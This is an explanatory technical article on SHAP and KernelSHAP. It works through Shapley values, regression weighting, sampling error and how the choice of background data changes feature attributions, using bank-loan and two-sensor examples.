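# How background data affects the faithfulness of SHAP explanations

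## What does a SHAP explanation claim about a model?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output on one input at a time. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's existing debts, income and age to estimate a default risk of 0.70. A SHAP explanation of that output gives each feature in the applicant's record (the explained input) a number called an attribution, say +0.30 for debts, +0.25 for income and −0.05 for age. The attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's 0.70 and a base value of 0.20, which represents the model's output when it has none of the applicant's details.

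Computing the attributions requires knowing what the model would output if some features were absent. SHAP methods simulate absence by replacing those features' values with values from other records, called the background data. Every explanation therefore depends partly on the model's outputs for composite records, some of which may not correspond to any possible loan applicant.

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the rule to single predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods share its additive form.

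### The Shapley value

Shapley asked how to divide a joint gain among people who contributed unequally. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the company earns 10 when only Ana works, 20 when only Ben works, 50 when both do and nothing when neither does. If Ana arrives first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ana adds 30. Averaging each person's contribution over the two orders gives Ana 20 and Ben 30, which add up to the full 50.

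The general rule does the same for any number of players. Write $N$ for the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ for what a coalition $S$, any subset of them, earns on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ satisfy this, because the players before $i$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and those after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. So the Shapley value is the average amount a player adds by joining, over all orders of arrival.

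Four properties, usually called axioms, single this rule out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof, which starts with simple games whose value is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. In these games, the dummy property gives players outside $T$ nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require the members of $T$ to split the 1 equally. Every game in which the empty coalition earns nothing is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines the split in every such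 game.

### From players to features

SHAP applies the rule to a model by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the sum to be divided. The output with no features present, $v(\varnothing)$, is called the base value. It is rarely zero, so SHAP subtracts it from the model's output and divides the remainder among the features as attributions.

A larger difficulty is that a company can open with half its staff, while a model that takes ten inputs generally cannot run on six. "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default," as Chen and colleagues put it. Somebody has to supply the game, which means choosing a value function: a rule $v(S)$ that gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. One early approach retrained the model on every subset of features, but that yields an account of many different models, and the user wanted to know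 about one. The usual choice keeps the single model and fills in the absent features. With $m$ background rows $b^1, \dots, b^m$ it is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x_S,\, b^k_{\bar S}),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the explained input's values for the features in $S$, and $b^k_{\bar S}$ holds row $k$'s values for all the others. Each term is the model's output on a spliced input, part explained input and part background row. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, then estimates the Shapley values of this game by regression. Other value functions draw the absent features in a way that depends on the present ones, and which is right remains in dispute.

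The uniqueness theorem does not determine which background data to use. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). With the single background row (0, 0), changing either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so each feature receives 1/2. With the row (1, 0), the first feature has the same value whether present or absent, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms.

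In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) conclude from such multiplicity that the uniqueness result becomes meaningless for model explanation. That seems a little too strong. Once $v$ is fixed, the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing the output, and Lundberg and Lee stated their version "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given treatment of absent features. But the criticism is fair when someone cites uniqueness as a reason to trust a particular set of attributions.

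The axioms hold for the value function $v$, but readers naturally take them to hold for the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model $f = y^2$ ignores its other feature, $x$. Nearly every row in their data is (1, 1) or (1, 2), and the explained input is a very rare row, (5, 5). Their value function averages the model over the rows that match the input on the features in $S$. The output is 25, the base value is about 2.5, and $x$ receives half of the difference, about 11.25. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because fixing $x$ at 5 leaves only the row in which $y$ is also 5, so $x$ does change $v$. The attribution of 11.25 is therefore not proof that the model depends on $x$.

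The bank's +0.25 for income is the weighted average change in $v$ when income joins the features already present, under the analyst's chosen rule for absent features. It isn't a prediction of how the risk score would change if the applicant earned more, or evidence that low income causes default, though Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers interpret SHAP values in both of these ways. Checking that the attributions add up to the output doesn't show whether the value function is sensible, because they add up for any value function with the right endpoints.

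### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard discussion of faithfulness, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). KernelSHAP has access only to the model's outputs, which suggests defining faithfulness more narrowly, as agreement between what an explanation states about a model and what the model does, on a stated set of inputs.

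Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat KernelSHAP and seven other methods as ways of fitting a simple function, typically a linear one, to the model over some neighbourhood of the explained input. They prove that however well an explanation fits over one neighbourhood, there is another over which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best simple function. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero and the bound is trivial. For the models people want explained, it is usually not zero, so calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without naming the inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed, similarly, that researchers grade faithfulness by degree and, as one option, by region of the input space.

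For most practical purposes, the inputs that matter are the ones the model receives in use. Their distribution is the operating distribution, which may differ from that of the training data. An input is off-distribution if it has zero or negligible probability under the operating distribution. An explanation can agree perfectly with the model on spliced inputs and still mislead readers about how the model behaves on the operating distribution.

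Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If the bank's model rejects a sound applicant because of a data-entry error in the debts column, an explanation that attributes the rejection to debts is faithful, even though the decision is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by human-provided correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

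Plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to its reader, is also separate from faithfulness, though researchers can easily confuse the two in an experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model reached its output. They worry most about cases like a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

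A reader may learn very little about a model even from a faithful explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows the general class a model belongs to and its prediction on one input. They call an explanation informative if learning it leaves a less complex set of candidate models, where complexity measures how well functions in the set can fit random labels. By this test, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general, but become informative if the person also knows that the tree is shallow. The result applies to people who have a single explanation and no further facts about the model, as many recipients of explanations do.

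### Three ways to leave the operating distribution

Critics who say that SHAP uses unrealistic inputs may mean any of three situations, and the remedies differ. All three occur in the multiplying model if its two features are sensors that always agree, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur in use. Bold marks inputs that never occur.

| Situation | Background row | Explained input | Spliced, only $x_1$ kept | Spliced, only $x_2$ kept |
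|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background row is off-distribution | **(1, 0)** | (1, 1) | **(1, 0)** | (1, 1) |
| Explained input is unusual | (0, 0) | **(1, 0)** | **(1, 0)** | (0, 0) |
| Only the spliced inputs are off-distribution | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 1)** |

Off-distribution background rows often come from an attempt to be neutral. Chen and colleagues note that if an analyst uses the average of every column as a single background row, a gender variable becomes half male and half female, a value no record contains. The base value is also affected, because it is now the model's output on an input that never occurs. Choosing real rows from the operating distribution removes this problem.

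When the explained input is itself unusual, no choice of background can make the explanation evidence about normal use, because the output being explained already lies outside it. A faulty sensor might produce such an input, and an engineer might have good reason to ask why the model responded as it did. The explanation can still be faithful to that one response. Value functions that rely on matching rows also run out of rows to match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of the explained input's values occurs anywhere else in the data, this kind of value function gives every feature the same attribution whatever the model does, which is why $x$ and $y$ tied at 11.25.

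In the remaining case, the explained input and the background rows are all ordinary, but combining them can produce impossible inputs. For example, putting a 22-year-old applicant's age into the record of someone with thirty years of employment describes a person who cannot exist. In the sensor example, the two impossible inputs determine the whole split of credit between the sensors. A second model that simply outputs $x_1$ agrees with the multiplying model on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no one could tell them apart in use. But with (0, 0) as background, the attributions at (1, 1) are 1/2 and 1/2 for the multiplying model, and 1 and 0 for the second. That difference is correct and useful to a programmer who wants to know which sensor the code depends on, but for an operator who cares only about inputs that occur, it describes behaviour the system will never show.

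## How does KernelSHAP compute its attributions?

KernelSHAP evaluates the value function on many coalitions by running the model on a large batch of spliced inputs. It then fits a linear regression to the results and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

For an explained input $x$ with $n$ features and a background of $m$ rows, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of coalitions. A list of $n$ ones and zeros represents each coalition, with a 1 for every feature that keeps its value from the explained input.
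2. For each coalition, copy the background table and overwrite the columns of the present features with the explained input's values. This produces $m$ spliced inputs.
3. Run the model on all of them.
4. Average the $m$ outputs to get $v(S)$.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from the ones and zeros.

The RDocumentation help page for the R package kernelshap also describes the splicing as overwriting columns of the background data. All the absent features in a spliced input therefore come from the same background row. If the bank's applicant keeps only her age, the debts and income both come from one other applicant, so they remain consistent with each other but may not be consistent with her age. Chen and colleagues point out that taking all the absent features from one row makes a milder assumption than drawing each one separately, which would also break the relationship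 between debts and income.

Most of KernelSHAP's computation goes into running the model. According to ModelOriented (2025), which maintains kernelshap, an exact calculation runs the model on $(2^n - 2)m$ rows, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of background rows. This count excludes the empty and full coalitions. With 100 background rows, explaining one output takes 102,200 model rows for ten features and about 105 million for twenty.

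### The regression and its weights

The regression fits an additive surrogate, a linear function of which features are present:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

In this function, feature $i$ contributes the same amount $\phi_i$ whichever other features are present. The model itself usually doesn't behave like that, so the surrogate can't match $v$ on every coalition, and the result depends on which coalitions matter most. KernelSHAP minimises

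$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(S)\,\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weighting function $\pi$ is the Shapley kernel, from which the method takes its name. It gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, each coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1/10, while each coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. Of the 1,022 coalitions, the twenty with one or nine features carry 39% of the total weight. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the guide to another implementation, justifies this weighting with the intuition that most of what one can learn about a feature's effect comes from removing it alone or removing everything else.

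For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the surrogate must match $v$ exactly, which amounts to two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x).$$

The first constraint sets the intercept to the base value, and the second makes the attributions add up to the total that the efficiency axiom requires. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two unknowns, so that software never has to handle infinite weights.

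Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that a regression with the right weights could return Shapley values, because a Shapley value is a difference of means and the mean minimises squared error. They prove that the Shapley kernel provides such weights. LIME, an earlier explanation method, fits the same kind of linear function, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, and those weights do not recover the Shapley values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) credits the least-squares formula, which is older than both methods, to a 1988 paper by Charnes and co-authors.

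KernelSHAP's regression is local in the sense that it compares the explained input with versions of it that have some features missing. The feature values in those versions can be very far from the original ones, so the coefficient for income is not the slope of the model's output with respect to income. People often call the result a local linear regression, which can mislead for this reason.

### Which value function does the software use?

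The regression works with any value function, so the Shapley kernel doesn't settle what $v(S)$ ought to be. Lundberg and Lee start from one definition and reach another by approximation, in their equations 9 to 12. With $X$ for a random input from the data distribution and $\bar S$ for the absent features, the chain is

$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,] && (9)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,] && (10)\\
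&\approx \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,] && (11)\\
&\approx f(x_S,\, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]) && (12)
\end{aligned}
$$

Equation 9 is the model's average output over inputs that share the explained input's values for the present features. If only age is present and the applicant is 22, it is the average output over 22-year-olds. Equation 10 is the same quantity written as an average over the absent features given the present ones. Attributions from this value function are called conditional Shapley values. They are hard to compute because the analyst needs to know how the absent features depend on the present ones for every coalition.

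Equation 11 drops the condition. The absent features now take their values from the whole population, whatever the applicant's age, and the attributions are marginal Shapley values. Dropping the condition makes no difference if the absent features are independent of the present ones. Equation 12 replaces the population with a single input, its average. This requires only one model query per coalition and gives the same answer as equation 11 if the model is linear.

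The standard software, the SHAP Python package, implements equation 11. According to its documentation, the KernelSHAP explainer simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that the feature takes in the background data. The documentation also suggests using a single reference value for larger problems, and an analyst who supplies the column averages for this purpose is using equation 12. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, note that the most common open-source packages use the marginal value function, although the original paper defined SHAP with the conditional one.

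So when features depend on each other, the software estimates a different quantity from the one in the original definition, though both are called "SHAP values". Janzing and colleagues defend the software's approach. They argue that equation 11 is the better definition and that approximating equation 9 more closely would make SHAP worse.

### A worked example with two sensors

Suppose that a control system reads two sensors that always agree in operation. Half the time both read 0, and half the time both read 1. The model is

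$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } x_1 = 1 \text{ and } x_2 = 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A programmer might have written the extra 10 to handle a disagreement that has never happened. In operation, the model always outputs 0 or 1.

The explained input is (1, 1), and the background has one row for each of the two operating states. The table shows every coalition. Bold again marks inputs that never occur in operation, and the last two columns compare the value function with the surrogate that KernelSHAP fits.

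| Features kept | Inputs sent to the model | Outputs | $v(S)$ | Surrogate $g(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | **(1, 0)** and (1, 1) | 11 and 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| $x_2$ only | **(0, 1)** and (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders of arrival. If $x_1$ arrives first, it raises the value from 0.5 to 6, and if it arrives second, it raises the value from 0.5 to 1. For $x_2$, arriving first changes nothing, and arriving second lowers the value from 6 to 1. The Shapley values are therefore

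$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(5.5 + 0.5) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 5) = -2.5.$$

The regression reaches the same numbers by a different route. Both single-feature coalitions have a kernel weight of 1/2, so KernelSHAP minimises

$$\tfrac12(5.5 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(0 - \phi_2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.5.$$

Without the constraint, the best coefficients would be 5.5 and 0, and the surrogate would match both single-feature coalitions exactly. But those coefficients add up to 5.5, which is 5 more than the required sum of 0.5. The constraint lowers each coefficient by half the excess, giving 3 and −2.5.

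That is why the surrogate is exact at the empty and full coalitions and too low by 2.5 at each of the others. The error arises because the first sensor adds 5.5 when it is present alone but only 0.5 when the second sensor is also present, and the surrogate has to use a single value for both cases, which is their average. Sampling does not contribute to the error, since the calculation used every coalition and the background contains the whole operating distribution.

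Splitting the model into its two terms helps explain these attributions. Janzing and colleagues work through the first term, $f = x_1$, with the same two equally likely states. With marginal expectations, the second sensor gets zero, so at (1, 1) the first gets the full 0.5. The second term, the extra 10, comes from a branch of code that never runs in operation, but it does run for one of the two background rows, on the spliced input (1, 0). Averaged over both rows, it adds 5 to the value of keeping $x_1$ alone. The Shapley formula turns that into +2.5 for the first sensor and −2.5 for the second, each five times the size of the 0.5 to be divided. By linearity, the attributions for the whole model are the sums, 3 and −2.5.

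The conditional value function of equation 9 would give a quite different result. If either sensor reads 1, both do, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 1, and each sensor gets an attribution of 0.25. This perfect dependence between the sensors is the strongest possible violation of the independence assumption behind equation 11.

### What sampling can and cannot fix

When the regression includes every coalition with its correct weight, it returns the exact Shapley values of the chosen value function. With many features, this takes too much computation, so implementations use a subset of coalitions.

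By default, the Python package uses at most $2n + 2048$ coalitions per explanation for $n$ features. For eleven features this is 2,070, enough to cover all 2,046 coalitions between the empty and the full one. For twenty features it is 2,088 out of more than a million. Choosing coalitions purely at random would produce many duplicates, because the kernel gives large weights to the smallest and largest ones. ModelOriented's package instead lists the smallest and largest coalitions, gives them their exact weights, and samples only from the rest. According to ModelOriented, the Python package uses a similar mixture.

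The standard analysis of the remaining error is Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*. Let $Z$ be a coalition, written as a column of ones and zeros and drawn with probability proportional to its kernel weight, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The exact solution of the regression is

$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - \bigl(v(N) - v(\varnothing)\bigr)}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right),$$

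$$A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\,(v(Z) - v(\varnothing))\bigr].$$

The matrix $A$ records how often each pair of features appears together. Unlike $b$, it doesn't require model outputs, so it can be calculated exactly. The original KernelSHAP nevertheless estimates both from the same sample of coalitions, which makes its statistical behaviour difficult to analyse. Covert and Lee proposed a version that uses the exact $A$ and proved that it is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average.

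The original version worked better in practice. Covert and Lee ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income data set and found that the original had almost no bias and much lower variance. When the value function is additive, for example, the sampled coalitions lie exactly on a linear function, and the original recovers it as soon as there are enough distinct coalitions to determine the coefficients. The version with the exact $A$ is still noisy in this case because $A$ has no noise to cancel the noise in $b$.

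Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Shapley Values* that the original estimator's errors approach a normal distribution as the number of sampled coalitions grows. The typical error falls with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. They also give a formula for the standard error, which was already accurate at 256 draws in a test with four features. Pure sampling was inefficient in that test, because there were only 14 coalitions to draw from and listing them all with their correct weights would have left no error. Mayer and Wüthrich add that the original estimator can't be unbiased, because a sample may contain too few distinct coalitions for the regression to have a unique solution, but this matters little at ordinary sample sizes.

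Pairing each sampled coalition $S$ with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, improves the estimates with little extra computation. Covert and Lee introduced this for KernelSHAP, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it gives exact Shapley values when the value function contains interactions between at most two features at a time and there are enough distinct coalitions to determine the coefficients. This works because each pair provides two measurements of the contribution of $S$, one with its features added first and one with them added last. An interaction between a feature in $S$ and one outside it is missing from the first measurement and fully included in the second, so their average includes half of it, which is the share that the Shapley value assigns. For the first sensor, the two measurements are 5.5 and 0.5, and their average is 3.

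Pairing doesn't remove all sampling error. Mayer and Wüthrich construct a value function of five features in which the first two have no interaction with the other three. With 100 sampled pairs, KernelSHAP gave the first feature an attribution of −0.8593, although the exact value is −0.8153. Sampling noise from the part of the function involving the other three features affected this attribution, even though its exact value doesn't depend on them. A competing method, which adds features one at a time along a random ordering and then along its reverse, gave the exact values for the first two features from a single ordering.

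The most accurate method for a given budget depends on the problem. When Chen and colleagues compared several methods, paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on models with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, it converged more slowly than methods that estimate each feature's contribution separately and can use more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

One source of error in the Python package is a default setting. Since version 0.47.0, the explainer has by default selected ten top features before the final regression, so a model with thirty features gets at least twenty attributions of exactly zero. A reader who knows the dummy axiom could easily take those zeros as evidence that the model ignores the features. A larger sample doesn't remove them, so an analyst who wants the full set of Shapley values has to change the setting.

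None of these improvements affects the choice of value function. Mayer and Wüthrich take the value function as given, and their standard errors measure only the distance to that function's exact Shapley values. In the two-sensor example, that distance is already zero. More coalitions, or more background rows from the same two states, wouldn't bring the results any closer to the conditional values of 0.25 and 0.25. If the example had enough features to need sampling, a larger budget would only narrow the standard errors around the marginal values.

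### What local accuracy guarantees

The second constraint, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the surrogate to equal the model's output at the explained input. KernelSHAP always satisfies it because the regression can only return coefficients with the right total. This helps someone account for a particular output, because no part of it is left out and the attributions are in the same units. If the analyst applies a link function, such as the log-odds transformation that the Python package offers for probabilities, the total is correct on the transformed scale instead.

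Because KernelSHAP forces the attributions to add up to the correct total, a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are well estimated. The total would be correct even if the estimates were noisy because only a handful of coalitions had been sampled, or if the kernel weights were wrong. In 2025, ModelOriented discovered that its package had been calculating the kernel weights incorrectly since earlier releases, an error that checking the totals could not have revealed. The effect on the attributions was typically very small, and there was none for models with interactions between at most two features, as expected from Mayer and Wüthrich's result.

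Local accuracy also doesn't limit the size of individual attributions. For the two sensors, any pair of numbers that adds up to 0.5 satisfies it, such as 0.25 and 0.25 or 3 and −2.5. An operator who has only seen outputs of 0 and 1 would probably be puzzled to learn that one sensor raised the output by 3.

The surrogate is guaranteed to match the model only at the explained input, though the word "local" can also suggest that it is accurate nearby. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the model would output if the first sensor read 0 instead of 1, and subtracts that sensor's attribution of 3 from the output of 1. The result is −2, which is the surrogate's value when only $x_2$ is present. The model actually outputs 0, both at (0, 1), where only the first sensor has changed, and at (0, 0), where the second has changed with it, as it always does in operation.

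## What changes when the background data changes?

The background data sets the comparison that a SHAP explanation makes, because the attributions divide the gap between the explained output and the base value, the model's mean output over the background rows:

$$f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(b^k).$$

SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for the explained input and its average output over the background data. Changing the background usually changes both the size of this difference and how SHAP divides it among the features, even though the model and the input stay the same.

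Linear models show this most simply. If $f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$, adding feature $i$ to a coalition changes the output on row $k$'s spliced input by $w_i(x_i - b^k_i)$, whichever other features are present. Averaging over the rows gives

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the feature's mean in the background. The formula holds even when the features depend on each other. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, work through a linear model whose second feature is a function of its first, and each feature's marginal Shapley value still depends only on its own weight, value and mean.

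Suppose the bank's model is linear and the predicted risk falls by 0.01 for every extra thousand of annual income. For an applicant who earns 25,000, income receives an attribution of +0.25 if the mean income in the background is 50,000, as in the bank example at the start. It receives +0.35 against a background of accepted applicants who earn 60,000 on average, and zero against people who earn 25,000 on average. With a single background row of zeros, the attribution is −0.25, so a low income appears to reduce the risk. All four attributions are correct, because each measures the effect of the applicant's income relative to a different background mean.

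### One background row at a time

For a nonlinear model, the background's means no longer determine the attributions, but it is still possible to see what each row contributes. The value function is an average over the background rows, and the Shapley formula is linear in the value function. The attributions for a whole background are therefore the average of the attributions that each row would give if it were the only one:

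$$\phi_i(x;\, b^1, \dots, b^m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi_i(x;\, b^k).$$

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) proves this result and uses it to correct DeepSHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks. The original DeepSHAP used the mean input as its only background row, as in equation 12.

The two-sensor model from the previous section shows how much the rows can differ. It adds 10 to $x_1$ when only the first sensor reads 1. The explained input is again (1, 1), and inputs in bold never occur in operation.

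| Only background row | Base value | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(1, 0)** | 11 | 0 | −10 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the two operating states gives the earlier attributions of 3 and −2.5. Using (0, 0) alone doubles both. In general, if (0, 0) makes up a share $p$ of the operating rows, the attributions are $6p$ and $-5p$. For example, if an engineer logged the background during a quiet week and 90% of the rows are (0, 0), the attributions are 5.4 and −4.5.

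The row (1, 0) causes a more serious problem. Its base value is 11, which the model never outputs in operation. The explanation then attributes a fall from 11 to 1 entirely to the second sensor, although that fall never happened. An operator could reasonably conclude that this sensor was preventing a dangerous output.

Backgrounds like this can arise by accident. If an analyst shuffles each sensor's column separately, the result contains all four combinations in equal proportions. The attributions are then 1.75 and −3.75, and the base value is 3, which the model never outputs.

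When a background row has the same value for a feature as the explained input, swapping that value changes nothing, so the feature receives zero from that row. This explains the zeros in the table and a bias in image explanations that Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) reported in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They explained a classifier of small photographs using either an all-black image or 1,000 random training images as the background. The black background gave dark pixels very little attribution, even in parts of the picture that looked important by eye, because a black pixel can't receive any credit when compared with another black pixel. The training images gave those parts substantial credit.

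### What do the usual backgrounds compare?

The table lists common choices of background data and the question each is used to answer. The last column covers only the background rows, since even realistic rows can produce unrealistic spliced inputs.

| Background | Why this output and not… | When the rows are off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | the output for an input of zeros? | When the features are never all zero in use |
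| Column means | the output for an input that is average in every column? | Often, especially with categories or dependent features |
| k-means centres | the mean output for a few group averages? | When a group's average matches no real combination |
| Training rows | the mean output on the training data? | When operation has changed, or the training data never resembled it |
| One class or subgroup | the mean output for, say, accepted applicants? | When the group's records are out of date or no longer occur |
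| Recent deployment data | the mean output on recent inputs? | When the log contains faults or conditions have since changed |

A model's output for the average input can differ from its average output, though people easily confuse the two. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) illustrates the difference with the model $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 2, but its output at the average input (0, 0) is 1. An analyst who uses the mean input as background therefore divides $f(x) - 1$ among the features, while the reader probably assumes a comparison with the average output of 2. The discrepancy comes from the squared term, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

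Hentschel proposes choosing real rows whose outputs are close to the model's average output. He tested this on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, measuring how far each background's mean output was from the network's average output. On a standardised scale, the distance was 2.13 for an all-black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random training images and 0.16 for 100 images selected by his method. The first two distances are a good argument against using a single artificial image as the background. The method's advantage over random images is less informative, because it selects images to make this distance small.

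The question of why an output differs from the average determines the base value, but many backgrounds share that base value, including a background of every training row. Hentschel therefore goes too far in calling his method's background canonical for that question. In the sensor example, the column means form the row (0.5, 0.5), which has the same base value, 0.5, as the two operating states together. But using that row as the background gives attributions of 0.5 and 0 instead of 3 and −2.5, because the code happens to treat a reading of 0.5 as different from 0. Hentschel's rule would keep both operating states, which are equally far from the average output, and so return 3 and −2.5. He acknowledges that his method doesn't make the spliced inputs realistic.

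Using a subgroup as the background data is useful when the whole population is the wrong comparison. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model that uses US health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. When they compared an older man with everyone in the survey, SHAP attributed much of his predicted risk to his age and sex. When they compared him only with older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less and physical activity contributed much more. A doctor would probably find the second explanation more helpful, because the patient can change how active he is. To find suitable subgroups, Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest clustering the data by characteristics that people can't change, such as age and sex.

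But by the rule for matching values, the attribution to sex had to be zero whatever the model did, because every row in the background was male, like the patient. An auditor who used this background to check for sex discrimination would find none, even in a model that added ten points of risk to every man. Using a subgroup as the background removes the features that define it from the explanation, which is fine for advising the patient but would badly mislead an audit of those features.

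### Counterfactual backgrounds

Rejected applicants usually want to know what they would need to change. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that the usual backgrounds are poorly suited to answering this question. Comparing a first-time borrower with the average customer, who may own a home and have had an account for decades, highlights differences that the borrower can do little about. Restricting the background to accepted applicants helps only partly, because many of them will still be very different from the borrower.

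For a rejected applicant, Counterfactual SHAP uses the most similar accepted applicants as background data. In the experiments, these were the 100 nearest training rows that the model had classified the other way. The attributions then address why the model rejected this person but accepted similar people. An attribution alone doesn't show which way to change a feature, so each explanation also indicates whether the applicant's value is above or below these neighbours' average.

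Albini and colleagues tested Counterfactual SHAP on two lending data sets and one of wine quality, using tree-based models and up to 4,000 rejected cases from each data set. For each case, they changed only the few highest-ranked features, in the suggested directions, until the decision flipped, and measured how far the case had moved through the population's percentiles. They compared the method with SHAP using three other backgrounds: all training rows, rows with the opposite label and rows with the opposite prediction. On all three data sets, Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller move than these alternatives more often than a larger one.

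This is reasonable evidence that the method suits its purpose, although the people were simulated. The comparison also varied both the attributions and the directions of change. Counterfactual SHAP took its directions from the applicant's neighbours, while the competing explanations used one direction per feature for the whole data set, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions.

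A background that depends on the explained input also makes explanations harder to compare. Two rejected applicants have different backgrounds and different base values, so a larger attribution to debts for one of them doesn't mean that debts counted for more in her case. A bank that wants to compare explanations across customers needs to use the same background for all of them.

### Training data that no longer matches operation

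Training rows are the most common first choice of background data, and Lee and colleagues, for instance, use them by default. As long as the model receives the same kind of inputs in use as it did in training, a large sample of training rows and a large sample of recent inputs will give nearly the same attributions.

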